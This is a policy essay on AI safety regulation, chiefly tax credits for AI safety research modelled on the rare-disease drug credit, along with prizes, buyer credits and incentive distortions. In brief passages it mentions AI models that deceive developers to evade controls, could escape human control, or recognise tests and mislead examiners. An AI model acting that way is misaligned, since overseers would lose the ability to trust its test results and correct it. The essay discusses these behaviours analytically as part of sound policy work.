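Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is more doubtful that a useful test exists. It compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of research, regulation and crashes. On this view, nobody can certify a model as safe yet, because safety tests depend on knowledge from past mistakes. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that people should examine how a catastrophe could happen before trusting precise-looking estimates of its probability.

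Opponents of waiting reply that the evidence won't appear by itself. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to check what leading developers say about safety. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) attributes this to private companies owning nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and employing most of the people who could test frontier models. Independent researchers often can't get full access to the models or their training data. Unless someone requires the companies to share them, a legislature that waits five years for better evidence may have little more than it started with.

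In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says Congress already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves. Schiff wants the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of rule. The argument for waiting is persuasive when applied to a law that would classify a model as safe if it scored 95 on some benchmark, because such a law could reward the wrong work for years. The argument is much weaker when applied to a law that requires companies to keep their test results, record what happens after release and show both to a regulator, because researchers will need those records to find out if a test is useless.

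A duty like this would also help build the log of test scores and later harms that Schultzberg's method needs. Companies would have to spend time and money on it, and the regulator would have to protect their secrets, but these burdens are small compared with the harm of enforcing a pass mark on a test that measures the wrong thing.

Semafor notes that if a model could one day permanently escape human control, society could not risk learning by trial and error. A log of ordinary incidents might include warning signs, but it would never contain many examples of such an escape. Lawmakers who take this danger seriously would have to act on less evidence than the FDA requires for a drug.

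Even a duty to report safety incidents depends on how the law defines an incident. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. FRONTIER, as introduced, would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. This broader definition would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, but it would also capture near misses like the ones that led California to take Waymo's cars off its freeways before anyone was injured.

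## The tax credit for rare-disease drugs: what it borrows from the drug regulator

Governments can also pay companies to do work they would otherwise neglect. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their AI safety credit on the credit for rare-disease drugs that Congress created in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Developing a drug costs roughly the same however many people have the disease, so companies had little reason to work on diseases with few patients. Yin (2006) recounts in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* that companies brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Act.

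### Who qualifies

The Act originally covered any disease so rare that a company could not reasonably expect American sales to repay the cost of developing a drug. This test matched the problem Congress wanted to solve, but companies found it difficult and expensive to prove that a drug would lose money, and few responded. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A drug for a more common disease can still qualify if the company shows that it would not recover its costs.

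*The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a government inspector's report that called the patient threshold arbitrary and traced it to estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The threshold is a stand-in for whether a company would develop the drug without help, which is harder to observe.

### One claim, worked through

Section 45C of the Internal Revenue Code, *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, sets the credit at 25% of what a company spends on qualifying human trials. The rate was 50% until Congress halved it in 2017.

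Suppose a company develops a drug for a disease with 60,000 American patients. This table applies the actual rules to invented amounts.

| Spending | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | $4 million | No, because the subjects are not human |
| Small human trial before the FDA grants rare-disease status | $3 million | No, too early |
| Staff and supplies for the main trial | $6 million | Yes |
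| Fees to a contractor that helps run the main trial | $12 million | Yes |
| A scanner for the main trial | $2 million | No, because it is long-lived equipment |
| A trial of the same drug in a common disease | $10 million | No, wrong disease |
| A trial to help marketing, after approval | $5 million | No, too late |

The company spends $42 million, of which $18 million qualifies for the credit, so its credit is $4.5 million. At the old rate it would have been $9 million. If the company takes the full credit, it must also give up $4.5 million of tax deductions, which costs it $945,000 at the 21% corporate rate. That leaves a net benefit of about $3.56 million. The IRS claim form, *Orphan Drug Credit* (2018), also allows a reduced credit of 19.75% with no loss of deductions, which comes to the same amount.

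If a government grant pays for part of the main trial, that part does not count toward the credit. A trial abroad counts only if there are too few patients in the United States to test the drug there.

### Four facts from the FDA

To check this claim, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needs to know which trials were for a rare disease and when they took place. It relies on the FDA at four points:

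1. **Designation.** The company sends the FDA evidence of how many people have the disease, and the FDA decides whether to designate the drug as a rare-disease treatment. The claim form asks for the designation number and date.
2. **Permission to test in humans.** A trial counts only if the company runs it under the FDA exemption that allows people to take an unapproved drug.
3. **The link between trial and disease.** Spending counts only to the extent that it relates to the designated disease. The IRS's *Credit for clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases* (2011) adds that the testing must be necessary for FDA approval, and that its main purpose must be to gather the data the company needs to sell the drug.
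4. **Approval.** Eligibility ends on the date the FDA approves the drug for that disease.

The IRS still has to check the accounts and decide what a trial's main purpose was, but the FDA's decisions settle most of the medical questions. For example, the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201524021* (2015) let a company claim the credit for testing a cancer drug as a first treatment, because the FDA had so far approved the drug only for patients who had already tried another treatment.

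Under accelerated approval, the confirmatory trial can run after the drug goes on sale. Under the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201802003* (2018), spending on that trial can count toward the credit until the FDA finds that the trial has confirmed the drug's benefit or decides that the trial is no longer necessary.

A court can decide a dispute about the credit without having to consider whether the drugs work. In *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Toro (2023) had to decide how the rare-disease credit affects the ordinary research credit, which mostly rewards companies for spending more than they did in earlier years. The company lost the case, which involved about $1.2 million.

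### Paying for trials, whatever they find

*Bad breaks*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, calls an incentive input-based if it depends on what a company spends. The rare-disease credit is input-based, so the company in the example would still get its $4.5 million if the main trial showed that the drug was useless. Eligibility ends when the FDA approves the drug, so if the FDA never approved it, that cutoff would never apply.

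The Act also rewards results. Once the FDA approves a rare-disease drug, it grants seven years of exclusivity, during which competitors cannot sell the same drug for the same disease. Approval requires good enough trial results, so this reward depends on clinical endpoints.

Exclusivity is a crude reward for results, because a drug that barely passes gets the same seven years as a cure. It may also add little to the patents a company already holds. Bagley and colleagues cite a study which found that exclusivity outlasted every patent on the drug for 50% of rare-disease drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but for only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014.

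### Did companies run more trials?

The FDA had approved only 38 drugs for rare diseases before 1983 and a total of 882 by the end of 2022, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 40*. But science improved and drug prices rose over the same period, so the Act was not the only cause of the increase.

Yin tried to separate the Act's effect from these other changes. He started with a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that a patients' organisation had published shortly after the Act. Companies could not have added new diseases to this list to qualify for the credit. He then counted the new trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994 and compared diseases under the 200,000 limit with diseases over it. These averages come from his yearly counts:

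| | New trials per year, 1981–83 | New trials per year, 1984–94 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4-fold |
| 148 diseases over the limit | 19 | 70 | 3.6-fold |

If trials for rare diseases would otherwise have grown 3.6-fold too, the Act increased their number by about 80%. Yin's regression gives an increase of 68%.

The effect was largest in the first three years and then fell by more than half. Yin thinks companies began by testing drugs they had already discovered but shelved as unprofitable. The increase lasted, however, for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients. In the published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin suggests that a credit does less for the rarest diseases because it cuts a company's costs without raising its revenue. That explanation is plausible, but the group with more patients included only nine diseases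 in the 2006 draft, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

### Spending that would have happened anyway

A company can claim the credit for a trial it would have run without it. Brennan (2017), in *GOP Tax Reform Bill Would Repeal Orphan Drug Research Credits*, reports an Ernst & Young estimate that companies would probably not have developed 33% of rare-disease drugs without the credit. The biotechnology industry's trade group, which wanted to keep the credit, collaborated on the study. Even by this estimate, companies would have developed about two-thirds of the drugs anyway. If every drug attracted the same amount of credit, the government paid about three drugs' worth of credit for each additional drug.

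The 2017 cut to the credit should have been a good test of its effect on drug development. BioCentury's *Not so bad* reported that drug developers and policy scholars expected the cut to have little effect on investment, because companies could still charge high prices. A master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022), found that the cut was associated with fewer drugs in development. A single thesis is little evidence about the effects of a cut that Congress expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years.

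High prices have also made the patient count a worse guide to which drugs need help. Bagley and colleagues put the median price of a rare-disease drug in 2015 at nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times that of other drugs. Vertex earned $700 million in 2016 from Kalydeco, a cystic fibrosis drug first aimed at a mutation that only 4% to 5% of patients have. Like a surrogate endpoint, the 200,000-patient limit is easy to check, but it has become less closely linked to Congress's concern, which was whether a drug needed help.

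Bagley and colleagues suggest that the government could take back the credit if a drug earns more than the company forecast. Japan already requires companies to repay research subsidies when a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen. Such a rule would recover money from companies whose drugs turned out not to need the subsidy, though sales don't show how much a drug helped patients.

### Slicing up a common disease

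A company can also qualify by defining a disease narrowly. The FDA gave rare-disease status to Spheramine, a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's as a whole is not rare. Yin points out that a company expecting its drug to help all Parkinson's patients could test it on late-stage patients, claim the credit, and rely on doctors to prescribe it more widely.

His best evidence comes from six diseases, including multiple sclerosis, that grew past 200,000 patients during the study. New trials targeting any of these diseases as a whole then fell by 30%, while trials for subgroups small enough to qualify nearly quadrupled. Six diseases is a small sample, but prescription data support the same conclusion. Doctors prescribed drugs approved for a subgroup of a common disease more than three times as often as other rare-disease drugs with similar numbers of eligible patients.

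Yin estimates that 25% of the trials the Act generated were for artificial slices of common diseases. At least 10% were relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway under the name of the common disease. The other 15% were extra trials, but for drugs with markets too large to deserve the subsidy.

The FDA's *Drug Development for Very Rare Diseases*, however, reports that most designations from 2008 to 2017 were for diseases far below the 200,000-patient limit, with no increase close to it. This is some evidence that companies are not defining patient groups to fall just under the limit. They could still be choosing much smaller groups, since many common diseases have subtypes with only a few thousand patients.

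A narrow trial can also be useful. Humira, a very profitable arthritis drug, later won approval for four rare conditions. Bagley and colleagues used insurance claims to check whether doctors prescribed it more often for those conditions after approval. They found little change for juvenile arthritis or for Crohn's disease in children, perhaps because doctors were already using it. But for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending rose from $1.75 million to over $10 million in a year. All of these trials could have qualified for the credit, and only later data suggested which ones had given doctors new information.

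### What an AI credit could copy

The tax credit for rare-disease drugs does not depend on a trial's result, so AI's lack of clear endpoints is less of an obstacle to a similar credit for AI safety than it seems. An AI credit would first need a way to classify spending, so that the tax authority could tell a safety project from ordinary product development. Only a reward based on results, such as a payment for making a model safer, would need a measure of the safety achieved.

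Classification matters so much because, with a 25% credit, a company can collect up to $250,000 by renaming $1 million of research it was already doing, at almost no cost. It would lose $750,000 if it spent $1 million on worthless research just to claim the credit. The FDA's designations, permits and dates make renaming harder for drug companies, yet Yin still found a lot of it. No agency provides similar checks for AI safety research, and there is no equivalent of a patient count to settle whether training a model to follow instructions is safety work or product development.

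Endpoints do help the drug credit in two indirect ways. To qualify for the credit, a trial must be necessary for approval, and the IRS would struggle to apply that rule if the FDA hadn't decided what evidence it wanted. The approval process also gives companies a reason to run their trials well, because a drug that fails can't go on sale. By contrast, an AI company could claim a credit for a safety study and, under current federal law, release the model regardless of the results.

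## Proposed tax credits for AI safety research

Two American proposals would create a tax credit for AI safety research, one from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel and the other from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wrote its plan for Congress in 2025. However, no agency yet does for AI what the FDA does for the rare-disease credit.

### Two designs

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would begin with broad categories of spending that a company can document. Narotzki lists their examples: training staff in secure design, alignment research (which tries to make models behave as intended), testing against hostile users, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Companies could receive a credit, a faster deduction or a direct subsidy. In their earlier draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also require companies to keep detailed safety records, which the IRS would judge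 using its experience with ordinary research claims. The government would refine the categories as measurement improved.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue against waiting because a tax credit could change how AI companies spend their money. Drug companies already had plenty of money in 1983, Arbel argues, and the rare-disease credit changed how they spent each additional dollar. He thinks AI companies need the same kind of incentive. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by his account the team got 1% to 2%. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

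ARI's plan is more specific. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit of 25% for companies that meet four conditions:

- Their research falls within eight areas: security, alignment, robustness and fail-safes, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and human-AI collaboration.
- They spend more on it than they did the year before.
- They publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them.
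- They maintain a public safety framework, which California already requires of large developers.

The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult technical agencies about definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

### What $40 million of research would earn

Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains ARI's plan with a fictional developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying research. A quarter of $40 million is $10 million. Haykel treats this sum both as a credit and as income on which Matrix pays no tax, but these are worth very different amounts at the 21% corporate rate:

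| | Taxable income | Tax bill | Saving | Saving as a share of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $1,000 million | $210 million | – | – |
| $10 million of income exempt | $990 million | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25% |
| $10 million credit | $1,000 million | $200 million | $10 million | 25% |

Only the last row is a 25% credit. The same confusion can make a deduction look generous. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs. That would save them 10.5% of those costs, less than half of what ARI offers. The post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits.

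Congress would also have to decide which spending earns the credit. Haykel applies the 25% to all $40 million, so exceeding last year's spending only determines whether a company qualifies. Congress could instead credit only the increase over last year, or only spending above a fixed baseline. Suppose Matrix spent $35 million in the year before the credit began and would have kept spending that amount each year without it. Amounts in this table are in millions of dollars.

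| Year | Safety spending | Credit on all spending | Credit on all spending, if above last year's | Credit on the increase over last year | Credit on spending above $35 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 45 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 45 | 11.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 50 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Total | 180 | 45.00 | 33.75 | 3.75 | 10.00 |

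Over four years, Matrix does $40 million more safety research than it otherwise would have. A credit on all spending costs the government $45 million, which is more than the extra research costs. A credit on the yearly increase costs only $3.75 million but gives Matrix little reason to spend more, because each increase earns the credit once and then becomes part of the base. A credit on spending above a fixed base pays for exactly 25% of the extra research. The base would need updating eventually, since a fast-growing company would soon exceed it through ordinary growth.

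Under ARI's entry condition, Matrix gets nothing in year 3 for holding its spending at $45 million, but spending one more dollar would have earned it $11.25 million. If Matrix noticed this before the year ended, it would have a strong incentive to find another dollar of safety research.

#### Developers that lose money

A credit normally reduces a tax bill, so an unprofitable developer that owes no tax gets nothing from it that year. Companies can save unused research credits for up to 20 years, according to the Compute Law Blog. But if Matrix couldn't use a $10 million credit until it owed enough tax five years from now, the credit would be worth about $6.2 million today at a 10% annual discount rate. An unprofitable developer also has the most reason to cut research that brings in no revenue.

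As an exception, small companies can use the existing research credit against payroll taxes. PolicyRisk says this is limited to companies with less than $5 million in gross receipts, and to $500,000 a year, so it would not help a frontier developer. Haykel suggests making the safety credit refundable, so that the government pays the company in cash, or transferable, so that the company can sell it to one that owes tax. Either change would help developers that are losing money, but it would also let a company profit sooner from a false claim.

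### The research credit companies already have

American companies can already claim a tax credit for much of their safety research. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022) describes two versions, both of which reward spending above a base. The simpler one pays 14% of research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents at once, but it also raises the base, which reduces the company's credits by about 7 cents over the next three years.

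The State of Indiana's *Internal Use Software* summarises the four tests that research must pass to qualify. The research must aim at a new or better product or process, rely on a science such as computer science, address a real technical uncertainty and use experiments. A more reliable product counts as better, so work that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice could well qualify. Work that makes the chatbot write better advertisements could also qualify for the credit at the same rate.

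A government that delays a safety credit until it has perfect measures continues to subsidise AI research in roughly the proportions companies choose, which supports the argument against waiting. If capability and safety work qualify equally for the existing research credit, a company that spends 50 times as much on capability as on safety gets about 98% of its credit for capability. For tax years that began after 2024, companies can again deduct domestic research costs immediately.

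The current credit is also poorly suited to some of the most useful safety research. Federal regulations require a company claiming the credit to intend its research to be useful in developing its own products or processes. A study showing that a safety technique favoured by every developer fails might help the whole industry without improving anything its author sells.

ARI says its credit should complement existing incentives, but this leaves open whether a company could claim both for the same spending. If it could, an extra dollar of safety research might earn 39 cents in tax benefits in its first year. The court case over how the rare-disease credit affects the ordinary research credit suggests that Congress should settle this in the law.

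### Four hard cases

ARI's eight areas are broad. "Human-AI collaboration", for instance, covers research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which could include a study of button placement in a chat window. Narrowing the list would not remove the difficulty, because some work is plainly both safety research and product development.

Developers train a model to follow instructions partly by rating its answers and rewarding the better ones. The same training can teach it to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to write a tidier spreadsheet formula. All of this could count as alignment, but few people would pay for a chatbot that ignored their instructions, so developers would do most of the work without a tax credit. If the credit covered only the refusals, a company would have to divide the cost of a single training run between teaching refusals and everything else the run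 was for.

Interpretability research can serve either safety or ordinary debugging. One engineer may look inside a model to find out whether it is deceiving its users, while another may use the same software to find out why the model keeps miscounting. A commercial guide, R&D Tax Credit Estimator's *R&D Tax Credit for AI/ML Companies*, already lists new ways of explaining models among the work companies can claim. Some of this research could be done outside companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that improving interpretability techniques doesn't require the largest models and suits academics, who want to publish. Funding that work through university grants would avoid arguments about whether a company's motive was safety or debugging.

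Red-teaming before launch is clearly safety work, but much of it isn't research. The existing credit excludes routine quality-control testing, as Swanson Reed's *The Distinction Between Quality Control and Qualified Research* explains. Inventing a new kind of attack might qualify, but running known attacks on a new model probably wouldn't, even though those routine tests may stop a bad release. If Congress required these tests, a credit for them would pay companies to obey the law.

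**Security of model weights.** ARI's list explicitly includes protection against unauthorised access. Good security benefits the public, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. It also benefits the company, because the weights are among its most valuable property. The existing credit generally excludes software that a company develops mainly for its own use, unless regulations allow it (Federal Register, 2016), so some security work may not qualify today. Security work is also hard to reconcile with ARI's publication rule, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an intruder.

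The useful test in all four cases is whether the company would have done the work without the credit. The original rare-disease law used a similar test, which companies found hard to meet.

### Who could classify the work

The simplest approach is to list the eligible research in the statute, so that companies would know in advance roughly what they could claim. But a list defines research by subject, and the hard cases depend on the purpose of the research. The list would also go out of date quickly, and one written in 2020 might have left out work on AI agents that now seems urgent.

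A technical agency could approve projects beforehand, as the FDA designates drugs. Norway does this for research in general. Its research council must approve a project before a company can claim the research tax credit. The natural American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff could probably tell a serious safety project from a product launch relabelled as safety research. However, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the center's funding for the 2026 financial year at no more than $10 million, the same as the credit for Matrix alone. The center would need more staff and would have to approve whole research programmes, because researchers change their experiments too often to seek permission for each one.

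Outside experts could instead attest to a company's claim, an approach Arbel says he and Eyal-Cohen develop in their article. Such checks are easier when an engineer can measure something physical, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. For the carbon-capture credit, the IRS (2025) offers a safe harbour, a prescribed way for companies to establish how much stored carbon they can claim for. An AI safety expert would have to judge a company's reasons for running an experiment while being paid by that company.

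That leaves the IRS to audit claims afterwards. According to the Stanford brief from SIEPR, the agency already struggles to audit the ordinary research credit, and fear of scrutiny discourages companies from claiming it and from doing research. An audit three years later would also concern a model that nobody uses any more.

I think the best arrangement would combine these. Congress could write a fairly narrow list, and before starting each project, companies could file a page saying what danger it addresses and what they expect to learn. The technical agency would check a sample, and the IRS could reclaim the money if the work turned out to be something else. Filing in advance would make it much harder for a company to invent a safety purpose after its accounts were closed, though it wouldn't prove the company's motives. There are few enough frontier developers that officials could read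 every large claim.

### How much would companies relabel?

The best evidence comes from China, where from 2008 a large company could pay 15% tax instead of 25% if it spent at least 3% of its revenue on research and met the scheme's other requirements. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied companies' tax returns in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Under this scheme, a large company with revenue of 1 billion yuan, taxable profit of 100 million and research spending of 28 million would be 2 million yuan short of the threshold. If it met the other requirements and relabelled 2 million yuan of office costs as research, it would save about 10 million yuan in tax.

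Many companies reported spending just above the threshold. Their other administrative costs dropped suddenly at that threshold, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of companies' choices to this pattern and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending on average. The share ranged from 4.3% for a company at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th.

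The tax cut also increased real research spending, by 16.4% for the median company among those that responded in the model. The estimate of about a quarter can't be applied directly to American AI companies, because it comes from large Chinese manufacturers facing an unusually steep reward, and Chen and colleagues expect relabelling to be worse in developing economies. But incorrect claims are a problem in wealthy countries too. The British tax authority estimated that error and fraud, including honest mistakes, accounted for 16.7% of the cost of its research tax reliefs in 2020–21.

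ARI's entry condition would create the same kind of threshold as the Chinese scheme. Chen and colleagues found that overstating research slightly costs companies little, but the cost rises quickly as the overstatement grows. Matrix, one dollar short in year 3, would need only a small overstatement to qualify.

The first year would be the easiest to manipulate. Companies have never had to report safety spending to the IRS, so Matrix could define it narrowly when calculating its starting level and broadly the following year. Its reported spending would then rise even if its work stayed the same. The ordinary research credit requires companies to apply the same definitions to both periods, and a safety credit should have the same rule.

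#### Arbel's reply

Arbel calls the classification problem the most serious objection to research subsidies. But he thinks it would be "economically irrational" for companies to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, because they already have enough incentive to fund that research and a scandal would hurt them more than the diverted money would help.

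This is a reasonable response to diversion, in which a company takes money for a safety project and secretly spends it on something else. Relabelling is simpler. A developer with a $2 billion research budget could collect the same $10 million as Matrix by reclassifying 2% of its existing work as safety research.

The risk to a company's reputation is also small here. Tax returns are confidential, and a company that counted instruction training as alignment could defend that choice publicly because many researchers would agree. ARI's publication rule would expose some bad claims, but a company can publish a good paper on work it would have done anyway.

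A company that claims the credit by relabelling work already under way can spend the money on anything, including more chips. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, models subsidies to developers competing in a race. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often make things worse. The model covers subsidies to developers rather than to safety research, so this result applies only to the part of the credit that pays for no new safety work.

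### What remains in the proposals' favour

The basic economic argument for a tax credit still holds despite these problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and that other companies can benefit from the results, so the market probably supplies too little of it. The argument is weaker for ordinary product safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses that use the same developer's AI. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations may lose customers, so it has a reason to pay for further safety training. In the model, competition generally pushes such businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the developer may invest too little, because it doesn't capture the full value of making the underlying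 AI safer.

Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. For the errors the model does include, the result suggests that the credit should go to developers' general research rather than to final refinements of particular products. Publishing that research also makes sense, because other developers can then use it.

A credit can also be worth its cost when some of it is wasted. At a rate of 25%, the government pays less than a dollar for each dollar of new safety research as long as more than a quarter of the claimed spending is new. Suppose companies relabelled 24.2% of what they claimed, as in China, and a third of the rest was new, close to the industry-backed estimate for rare-disease drugs. About 25% of the claimed spending would then be new research, and the government would pay roughly a dollar for each dollar of it. Neither figure comes from AI, but a credit on all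 safety spending might come similarly close to the break-even point. For the same money, the government could fund the research through a grant and choose the project itself.

A credit is less certain to change a developer's mind. If a safety project and a product each cost $10 million, the credit makes the safety project $2.5 million cheaper, which matters only if the choice was already close. Haykel quotes a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, who said the team sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A credit that covered only salaries would not have solved that problem, and even a discount on computing might not outweigh the profit from using the same chips for a popular product.

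Starting with imperfect categories still seems better than waiting for perfect ones, provided that Congress starts narrow rather than broad, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would. Companies that have claimed a credit for years will fight to keep it, so adding a category later should be easier than removing one. ARI's ten-year expiry date helps with removal, but three or four years would suit this field better. The claims would also give the government its first consistent record of what companies spend on safety, which it could use to revise the categories.

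Tax measures have a practical advantage in a divided Congress. Faivre and Cen note that major tax legislation can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster. In March 2025, ARI began urging Republicans to include its credit in that year's reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The package became law in July without the credit.

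No legislature appears to have enacted a tax credit for AI safety research. In September, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) reported that no bill offering tax incentives for AI security audits, a related idea, had advanced beyond the proposal stage in the United States or Britain. Much of the political interest since then has been in taxing AI companies. Faivre and Cen describe a Senate bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and a Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use.

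## Paying for results and charging for harm

A research tax credit pays a company for what it spends, even if its models become no safer. A government could instead pay only for a measured improvement in safety, or charge companies for the harm their models do. Either way, companies could choose their own methods, but much more money would depend on how safety or harm is measured.

### A prize for the first to reach a milestone

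Rehse and Valet (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose a prize scheme on behalf of ZEW, a German economic research institute. It would work roughly like this:

1. With advice from a board of experts, the European Union sets a series of safety milestones. One could concern how often a model gets facts right when a user explicitly asks for accuracy.
2. The EU also measures ordinary performance, because a model that never answered anything would be perfectly safe.
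3. Testers try to make each model misbehave, and others check what they find.
4. The first developer to reach a milestone receives a fixed sum. The others can compete for the next one.

The scheme avoids the classification problem that tax credits have, because nobody has to decide whether a project was safety research. Rehse and Valet accept that the measures would be imperfect, but point out that imperfect measures of capability were good enough to guide billions in investment. That comparison is a little generous, because investors could also see whether customers paid for the models, and a safety prize has no similar check.

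Rehse and Valet worry about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. If the test counted forbidden words, for instance, developers could remove those words without reducing the danger. They expect a variety of testers to be hard to fool. To measure ordinary performance, they recommend Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. But in April 2025 Meta reached second place there with an unreleased version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation.

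Factual accuracy would be a risky first milestone, because scores on factual accuracy tests tend to rise with capability, so the prize might go to the largest model. A model could also pass by luck. If 20 models fall just short of the milestone and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring each apparent winner to pass again on fresh prompts would cut that to about 5%.

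The EU also has to decide how much to pay. Companies know roughly what a milestone would cost them but have reason to exaggerate. Rehse and Valet suggest asking a sample of them for the smallest prize they would compete for and how much they would pay for an advanced AI chip. Each company would then have to buy chips at the price named by a company that asked for a similar prize. A company that exaggerated its costs would probably have to pay more for chips, because its price would come from a company with more expensive plans.

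This clever scheme needs many companies that don't talk to each other, and Rehse and Valet count fewer than a handful competing internationally. The chip order would also have to be large. With an order of only 100 chips, a company could overpay by €15,000 per chip, or €1.5 million in total, to raise a prize by €30 million.

### A discount for buyers

Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for customers. Businesses and individuals would get a modest tax reduction, perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI services with a safety certificate. A company that spent $1 million a year on certified AI would save $100,000. The credit would reach foreign developers who want American customers. It would also help developers that owe no tax, because their customers would claim it.

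His precedent is the tax credit for energy-efficient products, which he says led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign what they sold. But an energy label certifies a physical quantity, such as the kilowatt-hours a fridge uses in a year, which anyone can check with a cheap meter. Even so, manufacturers have cheated. In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice found that two LG fridges could detect official test conditions and switch to an energy-saving mode. An AI model that recognises a test can mislead its examiners in much the same way, but users have no equivalent of the meter to check its safety themselves.

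Arbel's certificate would cover robustness to hostile inputs, safeguards against misuse, interpretable reasoning and resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well to hide different aims. Red-team tests provide some evidence about the first two. Deceptive alignment has no unit of measurement, and a model skilled at it would pass. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

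A discount also encourages people to use more AI. If a certified model gave 20% fewer harmful answers per query but its lower price led to 30% more queries, the number of harmful answers would rise by 4%.

### What happens to the work nobody measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why a strong reward can backfire when a job has several parts. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher spends more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity, even if everyone agrees that curiosity matters just as much.

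Suppose a company has 100 safety engineers. Some train its model to refuse known kinds of dangerous requests, and a public test measures how well it does this. The rest look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Each group adds safety points equal to ten times the square root of its size, which means each extra engineer adds less than the one before. The company values both groups' points equally, so it splits its engineers evenly.

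The government then starts paying for points on the test. If the payment is worth r times as much to the company as its own interest in a point, the best split for the company is:

engineers on tested work ÷ engineers on untested work = (1 + r)²

| Reward (r) | Engineers on tested work | Engineers on untested work | Test score | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 39 | 78 | 141 |
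| 1 | 80 | 20 | 89 | 134 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 126 |

With the largest reward, the test score rises by 34% while total safety falls by 11%. The government would see only the test score and might well call the programme a success.

The reward might also lead the company to hire more engineers. At r = 2, the team would have to grow to 125 before total safety returned to its original level, and only about 12 of them would be looking for unlisted dangers. If those dangers are the worst ones, the reward is not worth offering even then.

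Weaker rewards do much less damage. At r = 0.25, total safety falls by less than one point, and hiring two more engineers would more than make up for it. A small prize on an imperfect test is therefore easier to defend than a large one.

Hidden tests stop a company from training on the exact questions, but a company that knows the test is about refusals will still move its engineers to refusals. It works better if the government chooses at random which of the two kinds of work to test, after the company has finished its model. The company would then go back to splitting its engineers evenly between them. This only works if somebody can test whichever kind is chosen, which is hard for dangers that nobody has listed.

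Expert panels can cover some of that work by reading a team's reports, asking what it looked for and noticing what it ignored. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety, modelled on the Baldrige award, an American prize that recognises well-run organisations but gives them no money. His argument that companies can't easily fake prestige is more convincing for a medal awarded by a panel than for the public safety leaderboard he also suggests, because a leaderboard is another measured target. But panels can show favouritism, and their members can honestly disagree.

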